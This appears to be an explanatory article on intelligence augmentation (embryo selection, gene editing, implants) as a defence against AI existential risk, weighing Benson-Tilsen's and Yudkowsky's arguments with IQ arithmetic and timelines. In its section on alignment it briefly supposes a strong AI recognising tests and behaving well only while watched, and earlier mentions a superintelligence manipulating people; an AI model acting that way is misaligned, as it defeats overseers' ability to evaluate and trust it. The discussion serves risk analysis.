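# Human intelligence augmentation and existential risk from AI

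## What is proposed and where the idea came from

Human intelligence augmentation means any method that makes people, living or not yet born, better at solving problems by thinking. Candidate methods include selecting embryos by their genes, editing genomes and implanting devices in the brain. Much of the literature uses the terms "amplification" or "enhancement" for the same thing.

Some of the people who expect advanced artificial intelligence to threaten human survival propose augmenting human intelligence as a possible way to reduce the danger. They give two main reasons. Smarter people might solve the problem of making AI safe, which current researchers may fail to do. And in a society with more intelligence, fewer of the most gifted people might go into building dangerous AI. Critics reply that smarter people would also build dangerous AI faster, that they would arrive too late to matter,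 or that the technology would cause harm of its own.

### The risk and the research

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's population would be horrific, but probably not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild.

AI is on the list because of what might happen if machines out-think people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across almost all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. A contributor to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), a collection of short essays by scientists and philosophers, described superintelligence as the last invention humans would need to make, since it would be better at inventing than they are. The contributor expected it to be very good at planning and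 at manipulating people, thought it would probably produce weapons of all kinds, and left open whether the result would be good or bad.

Chief executives of major AI companies and some of the most cited researchers in the field have since expressed the same worry, signing a one-sentence statement that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, quotes the statement in a 2026 call for grant applications. Someone could sign it sincerely while putting the chance of extinction at 2 percent, or while running a company that is trying to build AGI.

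Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers, or humanity, intend. It is a research problem because developers train a modern system rather than programming its aims directly, then infer from its behaviour what it has learned to pursue. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more powerful or brings AGI closer.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on alignment research and now works on augmentation, divides capabilities research into two kinds. Large-scale research, which he calls "Red", uses enormous computing budgets to scale up ideas that already work. Exploratory research, which he calls "Blue", looks for new ideas about how to build intelligence, and a person can do it on an ordinary computer. He admits the line is rough. A government can find and regulate a giant data centre, but it can hardly regulate somebody thinking at a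 desk, which is the work augmentation would most directly improve.

### What "intelligence" means, and how much more of it

Benson-Tilsen's working definition of intelligence, in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), is the ability to solve problems when the limiting factor is thinking, as opposed to money, muscle or stamina. (HIA is his abbreviation for human intelligence amplification.) The definition includes mathematics, engineering, good judgement, philosophical ability, creativity, memory and even political charisma, but not kindness, determination or conscientiousness.

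In practice the definition narrows again, to IQ, because nobody can deliberately raise a trait that nobody can measure, and psychologists can measure IQ fairly easily. Proponents hope to raise intelligence in the wide sense, but IQ is what they could actually aim at. Benson-Tilsen concedes this gap, and also that raising only the measurable part might distort people in some way. He assumes that IQ contributes a good deal to the wider abilities, and a reader who doubts this has reason to discount the conclusions that depend on it.

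IQ tests are scored so that results follow a bell curve with an average of 100. The standard deviation (SD), which measures spread, is 15 points. About 16 percent of people score above 115 (one SD above average), about 2.3 percent above 130, and about one in 740 above 145.

The number of people at the far end of such a curve depends heavily on the average. Eight billion people with an average of 100 would include roughly 11 million above 145. But test makers set that average in rich, healthy countries, and if the true world average is 90, the same curve gives only about one million. Readers made roughly this correction in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*. For the same reason, even weak augmentation, a gain of a few points, could matter if it were widespread. Raising a whole population's scores by 5 points, with the spread unchanged, would nearly triple the share above 145.

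Strong augmentation means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points, or 2 to 3.3 standard deviations, enough to turn an average person into a genius or a genius into a world-class one. If everyone in a population gained 30 points, nearly one person in six would score above 145.

The IQ scale largely stops working for people who already score high. Someone at 145 who gained 45 points would be at 190, a score that about one person in a billion would have under the bell curve, and no test maker can calibrate a test on billions of people. "World-class genius" is therefore an extrapolation beyond the data. Benson-Tilsen lists this among the reasons for worry, since nobody understands the extremes of cognitive performance well enough to predict what a large number of such people would be like.

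### The argument, premise by premise

The case for augmentation as a defence against AI risk has two branches, which need different things to be true.

| | Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Alignment is too hard for present researchers to solve in the time they have. | Could smarter researchers solve the alignment problem? |
| A2 | Much smarter researchers could solve it. | Could smarter researchers solve the alignment problem? |
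| A3 | Those researchers would arrive in time, either because AGI is far off or because a pause holds it back. | Could augmented people arrive in time? |
| B1 | Augmentation would draw fewer gifted people into capabilities research. | Would a smarter society send fewer people into AI capabilities work? |
| B2 | Fewer such people would lower the risk. | Would fewer capabilities researchers slow AI? |
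| C | Faster dangerous work and social harm do not outweigh the gains. | Would augmentation speed up dangerous work more than safety work? Who would be augmented, and what could that do to society? |

All six depend on the technical question of how much anyone could raise intelligence, by what method and how soon. If the gain would be only a few points and would take sixty years, the rest hardly matters.

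A defender needs to establish only premise C and one of the two branches, A or B. Every premise within that branch has to hold, however, so modest doubts about each one can make the whole branch unlikely. Someone who gives A1, A2 and A3 a 50% chance each, and treats them as independent, is left with a one in eight chance that all three are true.

The harder alignment is, the more likely A1 is to hold and the less likely A2 is, so the two are not really independent. Branch A works only if alignment is too hard for the best people now alive but not for people two or three standard deviations above them, and nobody knows how wide that range of difficulty is.

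Timing is less of a problem for branch B. Benson-Tilsen, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as TsviBT (2026), grants in *New cause area* that if AGI comes within fifteen years, children born with augmented intelligence would largely miss the critical period. He adds that augmentation could still contribute by showing that humanity doesn't need to stake everything on AGI. That effect could begin before any augmented child grew up. But it depends on companies and governments changing course because of the promise of augmentation, which is a lot to expect.

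### Where the idea came from

A recognisable version of the argument appeared in 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about human reasoning and AI, where a contributor writing as Roko proposed cognitive enhancement as a way to reduce existential risk. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who had studied the economics of enhancement, replied that he did not know whether this would reduce such risks but thought it likely to help, since intelligence correlates with cooperation and long-term thinking. He cited work by the psychologist Heiner Rindermann in which education and cognitive ability had larger effects on democracy and the rule of law than national income did. After an article in *The Atlantic* by the futurist Jamais Cascio prompted further discussion, Roko added that countries with higher average intelligence scores tend to have more atheists, and that more intelligent people tend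 to avoid some common biases, though far from all of them.

Comparisons between countries or states are weak evidence for this kind of claim, and commenters said so at the time. Rich countries have better schools, health and governments all at once. Where researchers estimate a population's intelligence from school tests, good government may be raising the scores, rather than higher intelligence improving the government.

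The more lasting objection from 2009 was to premise C, not to the statistics. One commenter said that the most pressing risks, including AI accidents, come from the likely actions of fairly intelligent, well-meaning people. If so, having more such people makes the world more dangerous.

*Smarter humans, not artificial intellegence* [sic], another essay from the LessWrong community, went further than Roko by ranking the options. It argued that genetic manipulation is more likely than the study of AI risk to reduce existential risk in the short and medium term, and would also improve health and wealth. It based this partly on an analogy with the Dutch, who became much taller over a century, supposedly because people chose tall partners. Better food and health care probably explain most of that growth, so the analogy is weak evidence that mate choice could raise intelligence in the same way.

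The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the principle of differential technological development, which holds that society should slow dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. The principle is hard to apply to cognitive enhancement, which brings superintelligence closer but also gives people a better chance of working out how to control a superintelligence before one exists. The principle does not settle which effect is larger.

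Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers to argue that AI could kill everyone, said in a 2023 reply on Twitter that a new research organisation should pursue augmentation. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the idea in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Benson-Tilsen reads Yudkowsky as saying that once somebody has delayed AGI, augmentation is the main way to escape the danger, chiefly because very smart people would then solve alignment.

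Benson-Tilsen's pair of essays is the fullest treatment so far. The first, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025), argues in favour. Its first reason is deference to Yudkowsky, which is candid but gives a sceptic nothing to examine. Its second is a "reversal test": hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be an odd coincidence if today's level were the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. Benson-Tilsen notes that this is not a proof.

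The second essay, from January 2026, collects every reason he could find to think that augmentation would make things worse. He says that he doesn't believe many of these reasons as stated, but that some do give him pause. Advocates rarely write the case against their own project at such length, and the essay already contains most of the arguments that critics of augmentation make.

By the middle of 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had opened a funding round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", worth an estimated $2 million to $4 million, with money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund's stated rationale is that enhancement, especially of intelligence, offers humans a way to keep pace with AI. This is less specific than either branch of the argument, since people could keep pace with AI economically and still fail to align it.

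### What the essays take for granted

Benson-Tilsen states several strong assumptions in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He assumes that everyone dies if anyone builds AGI before alignment is solved, and that alignment is an extremely hard technical problem. He also assumes that people will keep pursuing AGI unless their reasons for doing so disappear or much stronger reasons against it appear. In his view, AGI has a substantial chance of arriving within ten years and also a substantial chance of taking many decades. He treats avoiding unaligned AGI as the top priority, and considers capabilities research always bad because it brings AGI closer.

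He also assumes that augmentation would be open to everyone. This assumption makes his proposal harder to defend, because he cannot answer critics by promising to augment only well-intentioned people.

Many AI researchers reject the first two assumptions. Some expect AGI to be dangerous but survivable, and some expect ordinary engineering to solve alignment as systems improve. TsviBT acknowledges "prominent optimists" and tells readers to notice that these optimists will not debate the pessimists. Even if they should, a refusal to debate is not evidence about how hard alignment is.

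Suppose the first assumption is too strong, and AGI built without a solution to alignment has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Using augmentation to prevent such a system from being built, or to make it safe, is then worth a twentieth of what it would be if extinction were certain. The social harms of augmentation don't shrink, and neither do the harms of delay, such as diseases that a safe AGI would have cured sooner. Premise C becomes much harder to satisfy, and the claim that capabilities research is always bad is no longer obvious to anyone who thinks AGI will probably go well.

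Relaxing the second assumption directly weakens branch A. If alignment is only as hard as a large engineering programme, present researchers may solve it with more money and time, and waiting a generation for better ones would be roundabout. Augmented researchers would still help, but only in the way they would help cancer research. Branch B is weakened a little less, because having fewer people racing to build AGI would give ordinary researchers more time to finish.

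## How much intelligence could be raised, by what methods and how soon

Parents can already buy a weak form of augmentation. When a couple uses in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, some companies will rank the embryos by predicted intelligence. Stronger methods are still being researched or have only been proposed.

Most proposals fall into two groups. Germline methods involve choosing or changing the genes a child starts life with, and reprogenetics is the general name for technology that lets parents do this. Adult methods are meant to improve an existing brain through gene editing, implants, drugs or training. An obvious advantage of adult methods is that nobody has to wait for a child to grow up.

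### Choosing the best of a few embryos

Doctors normally choose an embryo by how healthy it looks and whether its chromosomes are normal. In embryo selection, a laboratory also reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and computes a polygenic score, a prediction made by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Doctors transfer the top-scoring embryo to the womb first. The procedure doesn't alter any DNA, so the couple could have had the same child without it.

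The average gain over a random choice is:

gain = expected best of *n* draws × accuracy of the score × spread among siblings

Choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score out of ten would raise IQ by about 5.7 points on average, if the score explains 12% of the variance in IQ. This estimate is the product of three numbers. The first is 1.54, the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of ten random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. The second is the correlation between the score and measured IQ, which is the square root of the share of variance explained, or about 0.35. The third is the standard deviation among the embryos. Siblings get their genes from the same two parents, so their genetic variance is half that of the population. Since variance is the standard deviation squared, the usual 15 points shrinks to 15/√2, or 10.6.

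Real couples would gain less than this, partly because scores predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. Educated parents pass on their genes and also raise their children in educated homes, so a score built by comparing strangers picks up some of the effect of the home. All of one couple's embryos would grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them.

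In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev wrote that the best polygenic score of the time explained 4.9% of IQ variance within families. He used a large study of siblings to set a ceiling of 14% for any score of the usual kind. He then simulated 100,000 families, each using a score at that ceiling to choose among ten embryos, and found a gain of about 6 IQ points. Gusev notes that one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. A couple would never notice a 6-point gain in their own child, but it would be detectable across thousands of children because the test noise would average out.

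Ten embryos is also optimistic. The review *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk* gives four or five as the typical yield of an IVF cycle. Some embryos then fail to survive freezing, fail to implant or miscarry, so the couple ends up with their second or third choice. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, modelled these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016). Under ideal conditions, choosing among ten embryos with the best polygenic score available in 2016 would gain about 3 IQ points. When he used the egg counts and losses of two real groups of IVF patients, the gain fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points.

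Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that selecting embryos with the genetic scores available in 2019 would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average, with a wide range of outcomes. They also tested the method on height, in large families whose children had already grown up. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*, the child predicted to be tallest was the tallest in only 7 of 28 families, and was shorter than the family average in five.

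The companies now claim much more. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, a start-up that sells embryo rankings, announced a new intelligence score worth "14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Parents who choose the highest instead of an average embryo gain half of that, about 7 points, or about 5 points with five embryos. Nucleus reports that its score accounts for about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings. With that figure, the formula gives 7.1 points for ten embryos, so the company's arithmetic is correct and the only real dispute is over whether the 19% is accurate.

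That figure comes from Nucleus's own whitepaper. The company tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, using the verbal-numerical reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and then adjusted for the test's unreliability. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since parents care about a child's ability and not luck on one test, but it raises the figure considerably. If the test's reliability were 0.6, for example, the unadjusted figure would be about 11%, below Gusev's ceiling.

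The table applies the formula to each of these scores. The last column shows the result if doctors transfer the embryos in order of rank until one leads to a birth, and each transfer has a 50% chance of success.

| Variance the score explains | Best of 10 | Best of 5 | Best of 5, half of transfers failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% (Gusev, best score of the time) | 3.6 points | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |
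| 12% (the worked example) | 5.7 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 14% (Gusev, ceiling) | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 19% (Nucleus, 2026) | 7.1 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

For an ordinary couple, a realistic gain is between one and three IQ points. Someone who froze many eggs when young could do better.

A week before the Nucleus launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying that it could identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The recommendation and the claim of a modest average gain could both be justified, because the height results show that selecting by a score can raise the average and still usually miss the best child. Committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine went further, concluding in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all, as Freedom Bunker also reports.

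There is a limit to how much better scores will help. Branwen calculated that a perfect score for common genetic variants would yield about 9 points from ten embryos. More embryos help even less, because the best of a sample improves slowly as the sample grows. With the 12% score, going from 10 embryos to 500 raises the gain from 5.7 points to about 11.

Before any company offered embryo selection for intelligence, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) predicted in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* that selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years. Later estimates have mostly supported that prediction. Shulman and Bostrom also wrote that combining selection with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could make the effects very large.

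### What a small gain does at the far end of the curve

The argument about AI risk concerns exceptionally intelligent people, who are rare, so the average gain is a poor guide to how much augmentation matters. Suppose 1% of newborns gained one standard deviation in IQ, which is more than any clinic can offer. If IQ is normally distributed, about one person in 31,600 scores above 160, which is four standard deviations above average. In the group that gained, 160 would be only three standard deviations above the group's average, so about one in 740 would exceed it, making them about 43 times as likely to do so.

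The other 99% of births are unchanged, so the share of all births above 160 rises by about 42% (0.99 + 0.01 × 43 = 1.42).

For a gain of 3 points, the upper end of what an ordinary couple could expect now, the same calculation gives a rise of only about 1.3% in the number of people with an IQ above 160. For a gain of 45 points, which counts as strong augmentation, that number would be about 50 times as large. Most of the benefit comes from the strong methods, even if very few people use them.

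Roughly 130 million babies are born worldwide each year, over a million of them through IVF, so reaching one percent of births would require every IVF couple to take part, plus a few hundred thousand others. The calculation also assumes that the bell curve holds far out in the tail, and that the people who gain are a random sample of the population, which IVF patients are not.

### Editing, and selecting again and again

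Editing avoids the main limit of selection, which can only choose among the genetic variants a couple's embryos happen to contain. The best-known tool is CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place. Doctors have already used it to treat sickle cell anaemia, which requires changing only one gene in blood stem cells taken from the patient's bone marrow. *Part 1* of *The Case for Human Genetic Engineering*, an essay on LessWrong, explains why this success doesn't carry over to traits like heart disease risk. Tens of thousands of places in the genome each influence such a trait slightly, and CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place. Editing for higher intelligence faces the same problem, because many places in the genome each affect intelligence slightly.

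To use invented numbers, suppose each edit added a fifth of an IQ point and had a 1% chance of causing serious damage somewhere. A gain of 50 points would take 250 edits, and only about 8% of the cells would come through all of them without serious damage.

Editing embryos has a further problem that selecting among them mostly avoids. Many of the markers in a polygenic score have no effect themselves but sit close to a variant that has one. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so an embryo chosen for such a marker usually carries the working variant too, whereas editing only the marker has no effect. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, another company that ranks embryos, told SynBioBeta that editing many places at once "may be quite a few years away" (*Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*).

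Biologists could reduce the damage by editing stem cells instead of embryos. Stem cells multiply in a dish, so a laboratory could edit a batch, read the DNA of the results, discard the damaged cells and continue with the rest. Biologists would then have to produce a child from the final cell.

In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory makes embryos, selects those with the best scores, turns their cells into new eggs and sperm, and combines these to make more embryos. It then repeats the process, with no child born between rounds. The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* traces the idea to Carl Shulman in 2009 and describes possible gains of several standard deviations, since many generations of breeding would take only a fraction of one human childhood. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Branwen guessed that the method was more than ten years away, perhaps decades,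 and might cost between $1 million and $100 million. At that price, many families might have to share one set of embryos, so the children might not be related to the parents who raised them.

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) gives a worked example of strong augmentation. It starts from a genetic score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ, with an accuracy of at least one third. Raising this score by 10 standard deviations would raise IQ by about a third of that, 3.3 standard deviations or 50 points. He thinks several methods could do it. Iterated meiotic selection would put cells in a dish through repeated rounds of meiosis, the division that shuffles and halves the chromosomes to make eggs and sperm, and keep the best results of each round. Chromosome selection would assemble a genome from the best individual chromosomes.

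The 50 points are his own estimate and depend on a long extrapolation. Nobody alive has a score 10 standard deviations above average, so nobody knows whether the straight-line relation between score and IQ continues that far. The estimate also depends on how well the score predicts IQ within families, where prediction is weaker. With Gusev's 4.9% the gain would be 33 points, and with his 14% ceiling it would be 56. A gain of 33 points would still be large, but at 2.2 standard deviations it only just reaches the range for strong augmentation, and a stricter cut-off of 2.5 would exclude it. Repeated selection could also make the score gradually less accurate, because each round of genetic shuffling can separate markers from the variants they stand for.

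Benson-Tilsen's target is also much higher than a 50-point gain. He wants many people to be seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach under a normal distribution. A child of average parents who gained 50 points would have an IQ of 150, less than halfway from the average to that target.

He thinks the knowledge of genes is already good enough and that making a cell with the right genome is probably not that hard. The bottleneck is the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks on DNA and its packaging that determine which genes a cell uses. Natural eggs and sperm acquire a special set of these marks as they form, and an embryo needs them to develop properly. Stem cells grown in a dish lack them, and nobody fully understands which marks are needed or how to add them.

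An older objection applies to every method that copies or rearranges human genes. If evolution could easily have made people smarter with no drawback, it should already have done so. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law and lists several ways around it. A brain that burned more energy would have endangered a hungry ancestor, but it poses almost no danger to someone with plenty of food. Evolution also removes harmful mutations slowly, so a laboratory could select against them much more strongly. These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement, but they don't show that a gain of 50 points would have no side effects, and any side effects would be discovered in the first children born through these methods.

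Two methods would need no polygenic score. Cloning a brilliant person would give an immediate gain of three to four standard deviations by Branwen's estimate, but it is taboo, illegal in many places and barely studied in humans, and he doesn't expect anyone to use it at scale. A reader who commented on Benson-Tilsen's overview suggested using sperm and egg donors instead, and estimated that if both donors were four standard deviations above average, their children would average two above. This requires no new biology, but tests can't reliably identify such donors, and few couples want a child who is related to neither of them.

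### Improving adult brains

Gene editing in adults would use the same variants as germline editing, delivered into existing brain cells. Getting the editing tools into billions of neurons is difficult, and the tools damage some of the DNA they reach. Even perfectly delivered edits would come after many of the relevant genes, which are active while the brain is growing, have switched off, and after the periods when a child learns most easily. Benson-Tilsen's "optimistic ceiling" for the method, another personal guess, is two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. By his figures, adult editing could give strong augmentation if someone solved the delivery problem.

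Brain implants read or stimulate neurons through electrodes. Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would make anyone much better at hard problems, since nobody knows how to write a program that does useful work on the brain's signals. He has more hope for connecting brain tissue to brain tissue. About half of the human brain is white matter, the long-distance wiring between regions, compared with about a tenth in rodents. That wiring evolved despite its large biological burden, so more of it might help. But current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he estimates that a large effect would take more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from.

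Benson-Tilsen thinks linking two people's brains is worth trying because it might need a hundredth as many connections, although he isn't sure that two linked people would be much better at philosophy than two people talking. Surgeons might instead transplant a hundred million or more new neurons. A commenter who had spent several years researching augmentation thought this would be even harder than Benson-Tilsen supposes, because wrongly connected neurons do more harm than missing ones. The commenter also thought Benson-Tilsen was too pessimistic about computer implants.

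Brain emulation would scan a person's brain and simulate it on a computer, where engineers could speed it up, copy it and test changes. Its size would not be limited by a skull. Neuroscientists understand fairly well what a neuron does within a second, but they know much less about the slower changes that learning and thought depend on. Emulation could also add to the risk from AI, because a partly successful version could be a large step towards AGI or a mind with badly distorted values. One commenter cited a prediction market that gave emulation a 48% chance by 2039. Someone replied that this was weak evidence, since traders have little reason to tie up money in bets that take over a decade to pay out.

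Drugs and training are available now, but the gains are small. Stimulants keep people awake and focused, which helps a tired person more than a rested one, and increasing the dose soon makes performance worse. Benson-Tilsen calls drugs, brain training, better sleep and most kinds of brain stimulation "weaksauce", because they help people perform closer to their best without raising that best. A more speculative kind of drug would use signalling molecules to return parts of the adult brain to a childlike state of learning. He says he hasn't looked into this idea enough to know whether it makes sense.

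Education is the main exception, and he says little about it. The psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled the better studies in 2018 and estimated that an extra year of schooling raises IQ scores by 1 to 5 points. That is as large as the gain from embryo selection, and schooling can help people who are already alive. But most future researchers already spend twenty years in education, and nobody expects another ten to add 30 points.

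### Why Benson-Tilsen backs the germline

Benson-Tilsen opens his overview with a table comparing the methods, which he labels a table of made-up numbers. He is more confident about germline engineering, writing, "This is the way that will work." In his *FAQ* (2026) on whether AGI will come too soon for reprogenetics to help, he explains why he prefers it even to methods that don't require waiting for children to grow up.

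The main reason is that genetic research has more data to draw on. Billions of people have different genomes, and researchers can study which variants go with higher intelligence scores. Nothing comparable exists for implants or brain drugs. Testing a new treatment on one volunteer for a year gives one data point, and a doubtful one, because people get better at IQ tests with practice. Animal experiments are little help, since no known measure of animal intelligence carries over well to humans. The unsolved parts of reprogenetics, however, are mostly problems in stem cell biology, where experiments are quicker and researchers can use mice instead of people.

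He also expects other people to pay for much of the work, because parents and companies want the same technology to prevent disease and IVF clinics already have customers. Methods for adults would require brain surgery or something close to it, and he sees no similar demand among healthy people.

The argument about data is strong for a gain of a few points but weaker for a gain of fifty, because the billions of natural experiments show what happens to people with ordinary mixtures of variants, and nobody has run the experiment he proposes. Nobody has solved the main bottleneck in the germline method or the bottlenecks in the adult methods he compares it with. He can say fairly exactly what the germline method lacks, which is a reason to fund it but not much of a reason to believe that adult methods can't work. He more or less concedes this, saying he would probably leave reprogenetics to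 join an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project if someone started one.

### Laboratories and laws

In 2016, Japanese biologists grew mouse eggs entirely in the laboratory from the skin cells of adult mice and raised healthy, fertile pups from them. Progress with human cells has been much slower, and by the end of 2025 no one had reported a working human egg or sperm grown from stem cells.

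A team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a shortcut to making eggs from skin cells that year. They moved the nucleus of a human skin cell into a donor egg whose own nucleus had been removed, then made it discard half of its chromosomes. After fertilisation, about 9% of the eggs developed for around six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The cells had discarded chromosomes more or less at random, so the method lacked the control that strong augmentation requires.

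Around the time of Branwen's analysis, researchers were talking about lab-grown eggs for infertile couples within five or ten years. Ten years later, these are still not available, so any new forecast of five or ten years deserves some doubt.

Companies have nonetheless begun to form around heritable editing, meaning genetic changes that the edited person's children would inherit. Two American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced themselves in 2025. Both said they aimed to prevent serious inherited disease, and neither offered to raise intelligence. The precedent for their work is that of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

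Most countries with rules on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo forbid it. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed policies worldwide and found 75 countries that prohibited it, a few with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has used the budget to block trials. From the end of 2015, it barred the Food and Drug Administration from spending money to consider applications for them, and no trial can legally begin without the agency's permission.

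Rules on selection are looser. British law allows embryo screening only to avoid serious disease, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*, while some other countries have no specific rules. American companies sell screening openly, and Stein (2026) reported for NPR on Herasight's tests for height, longevity and IQ in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, wants governments to consider a ban, with possible later exceptions for serious diseases that appear in adulthood. A law that banned selection for IQ but allowed it for disease would do little to slow the underlying science, because nearly all of the technology is the same, though it would matter a great deal when a clinic chose which genes to select for.

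### When the first strongly augmented adults could exist

A child born today after ordinary embryo selection will be an adult in 2044, with perhaps two extra IQ points. Strongly augmented children would reach adulthood later, because none has been born yet.

On an optimistic schedule, biologists grow reliable human eggs and sperm by about 2032. They then need a few years to show in animals that repeated selection or heavy editing produces healthy offspring, and at least one country with good clinics has to allow the procedure. The first births might come around 2036. Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up. A commenter on his Effective Altruism Forum post preferred to count the 20 to 25 years until a child is an active researcher, which is a more useful measure for the argument about AI. Children born in 2036 would turn 18 in 2054 and begin serious research around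 2060.

A slower schedule looks at least as likely. If the epigenetic problem takes another twenty years to solve, and safety testing and legislation then take ten more, the first children would be born in the mid-2050s and start work as researchers around 2080. The first cohort would probably be small, since cautious parents would wait to see how the earliest children fared. Some readers of the overview expected AI to speed up the work. It might shorten the laboratory research, but it can't do much to reduce the time the children need to grow up.

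A method that works on adults could produce results before these dates. Benson-Tilsen expects that developing one would also take decades without a very large investment, and one commenter guessed that a newly augmented adult would then need about ten years to master a new field. Nobody has a design for an adult method that could be used to calculate a date.

A reasonable range for the first strongly augmented adults is therefore about 2054 to 2075, with the first augmented researchers some years later. There is a substantial chance that strong augmentation takes much longer or never happens.

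## Whether smarter researchers could solve the alignment problem

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the alignment problem is solvable in principle, but that humans are nowhere close to solving it and can't reliably tell whether they have. They consider a present-day researcher's confidence in a plan for aligning a superintelligence to be poor evidence that the plan would work.

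They compare the situation to alchemy. Some alchemists sincerely believed they knew how to turn lead into gold. Physicists today do know how, by knocking particles out of the nuclei of lead atoms. Knowing something ought to feel different from mistakenly believing you know it, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference. Chemistry got past this because the gold never appeared and an alchemist's mistake didn't wipe out humanity.

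### Why the first attempt matters so much

Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that AGI differs from most engineering problems, which people can solve with a poor theory because they can try again after a failure. Suppose a rocket designer understands rockets so poorly that each new design has only a 30% chance of flying. Over ten launches, she has a 97% chance of seeing at least one fly, and she can learn from the failures. If she gets only one launch, with everyone on Earth aboard, the chance is 30%. On this argument, AGI is like the single launch because a fatal failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Researchers therefore need a theory good enough to replace the missing experiments, and producing one takes a lot of thinking.

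A sceptic can answer that developers get more than one attempt, because they build a series of AI systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and can fix what goes wrong in the weak ones. How much this helps depends on whether a method that works on a system too weak to be dangerous also works on one that could outwit its makers. If it usually does, current researchers can learn by trial and error, and premise A1 (that alignment is too hard for them) looks doubtful. They would learn much less from the weak systems if a strong one can recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

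The ability to judge alignment plans may matter more than the ability to invent them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one plan in twenty would work, and that reviewers approve 90% of the plans that would work and 30% of those that wouldn't. A plan they approve then has only a 14% chance of working. If reviewers approved just 1% of the bad plans and still approved 90% of the good ones, that chance would rise to 83% with the same set of plans. Doubling the number of plans without improving the reviewers would leave it at 14% if one plan in twenty still worked.

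Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would be strict reviewers. Such people might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that thinking can sometimes replace trial and error, and cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity, his theory of gravity, from a few faint clues long before anyone could observe its effect on clocks in satellites.

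Einstein is a mixed example, though. In 1913 he published a version of general relativity with the wrong equations, and he defended it for about two years before replacing it. He found much of what was wrong himself, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But until then, one of the best physicists in history mistook a seeming solution for a real one, and he later spent decades on a unified theory that never worked.

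Research on bias is also discouraging. In 2013 the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed studies of myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in favour of what one already believes, and found that it had very little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen grants that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but he thinks this is harder when a danger feels concrete and near, and that understanding a danger better makes it feel more so. If he's wrong, fifty extra IQ points might help researchers devise many more ingenious plans without making them much better at rejecting the bad ones.

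### Seven standard deviations, and how many people

Benson-Tilsen bases his target of seven standard deviations above average on a guess about how hard the problem is. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he writes that getting through the creation of AGI safely will probably require solving philosophical problems that the present population couldn't solve in the few decades available. He doesn't aim higher because every further change to the process that makes a human being adds risk.

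If intelligence followed a normal distribution exactly, about eight living people would be six or more standard deviations above the mean, and probably no one in history would have reached seven.

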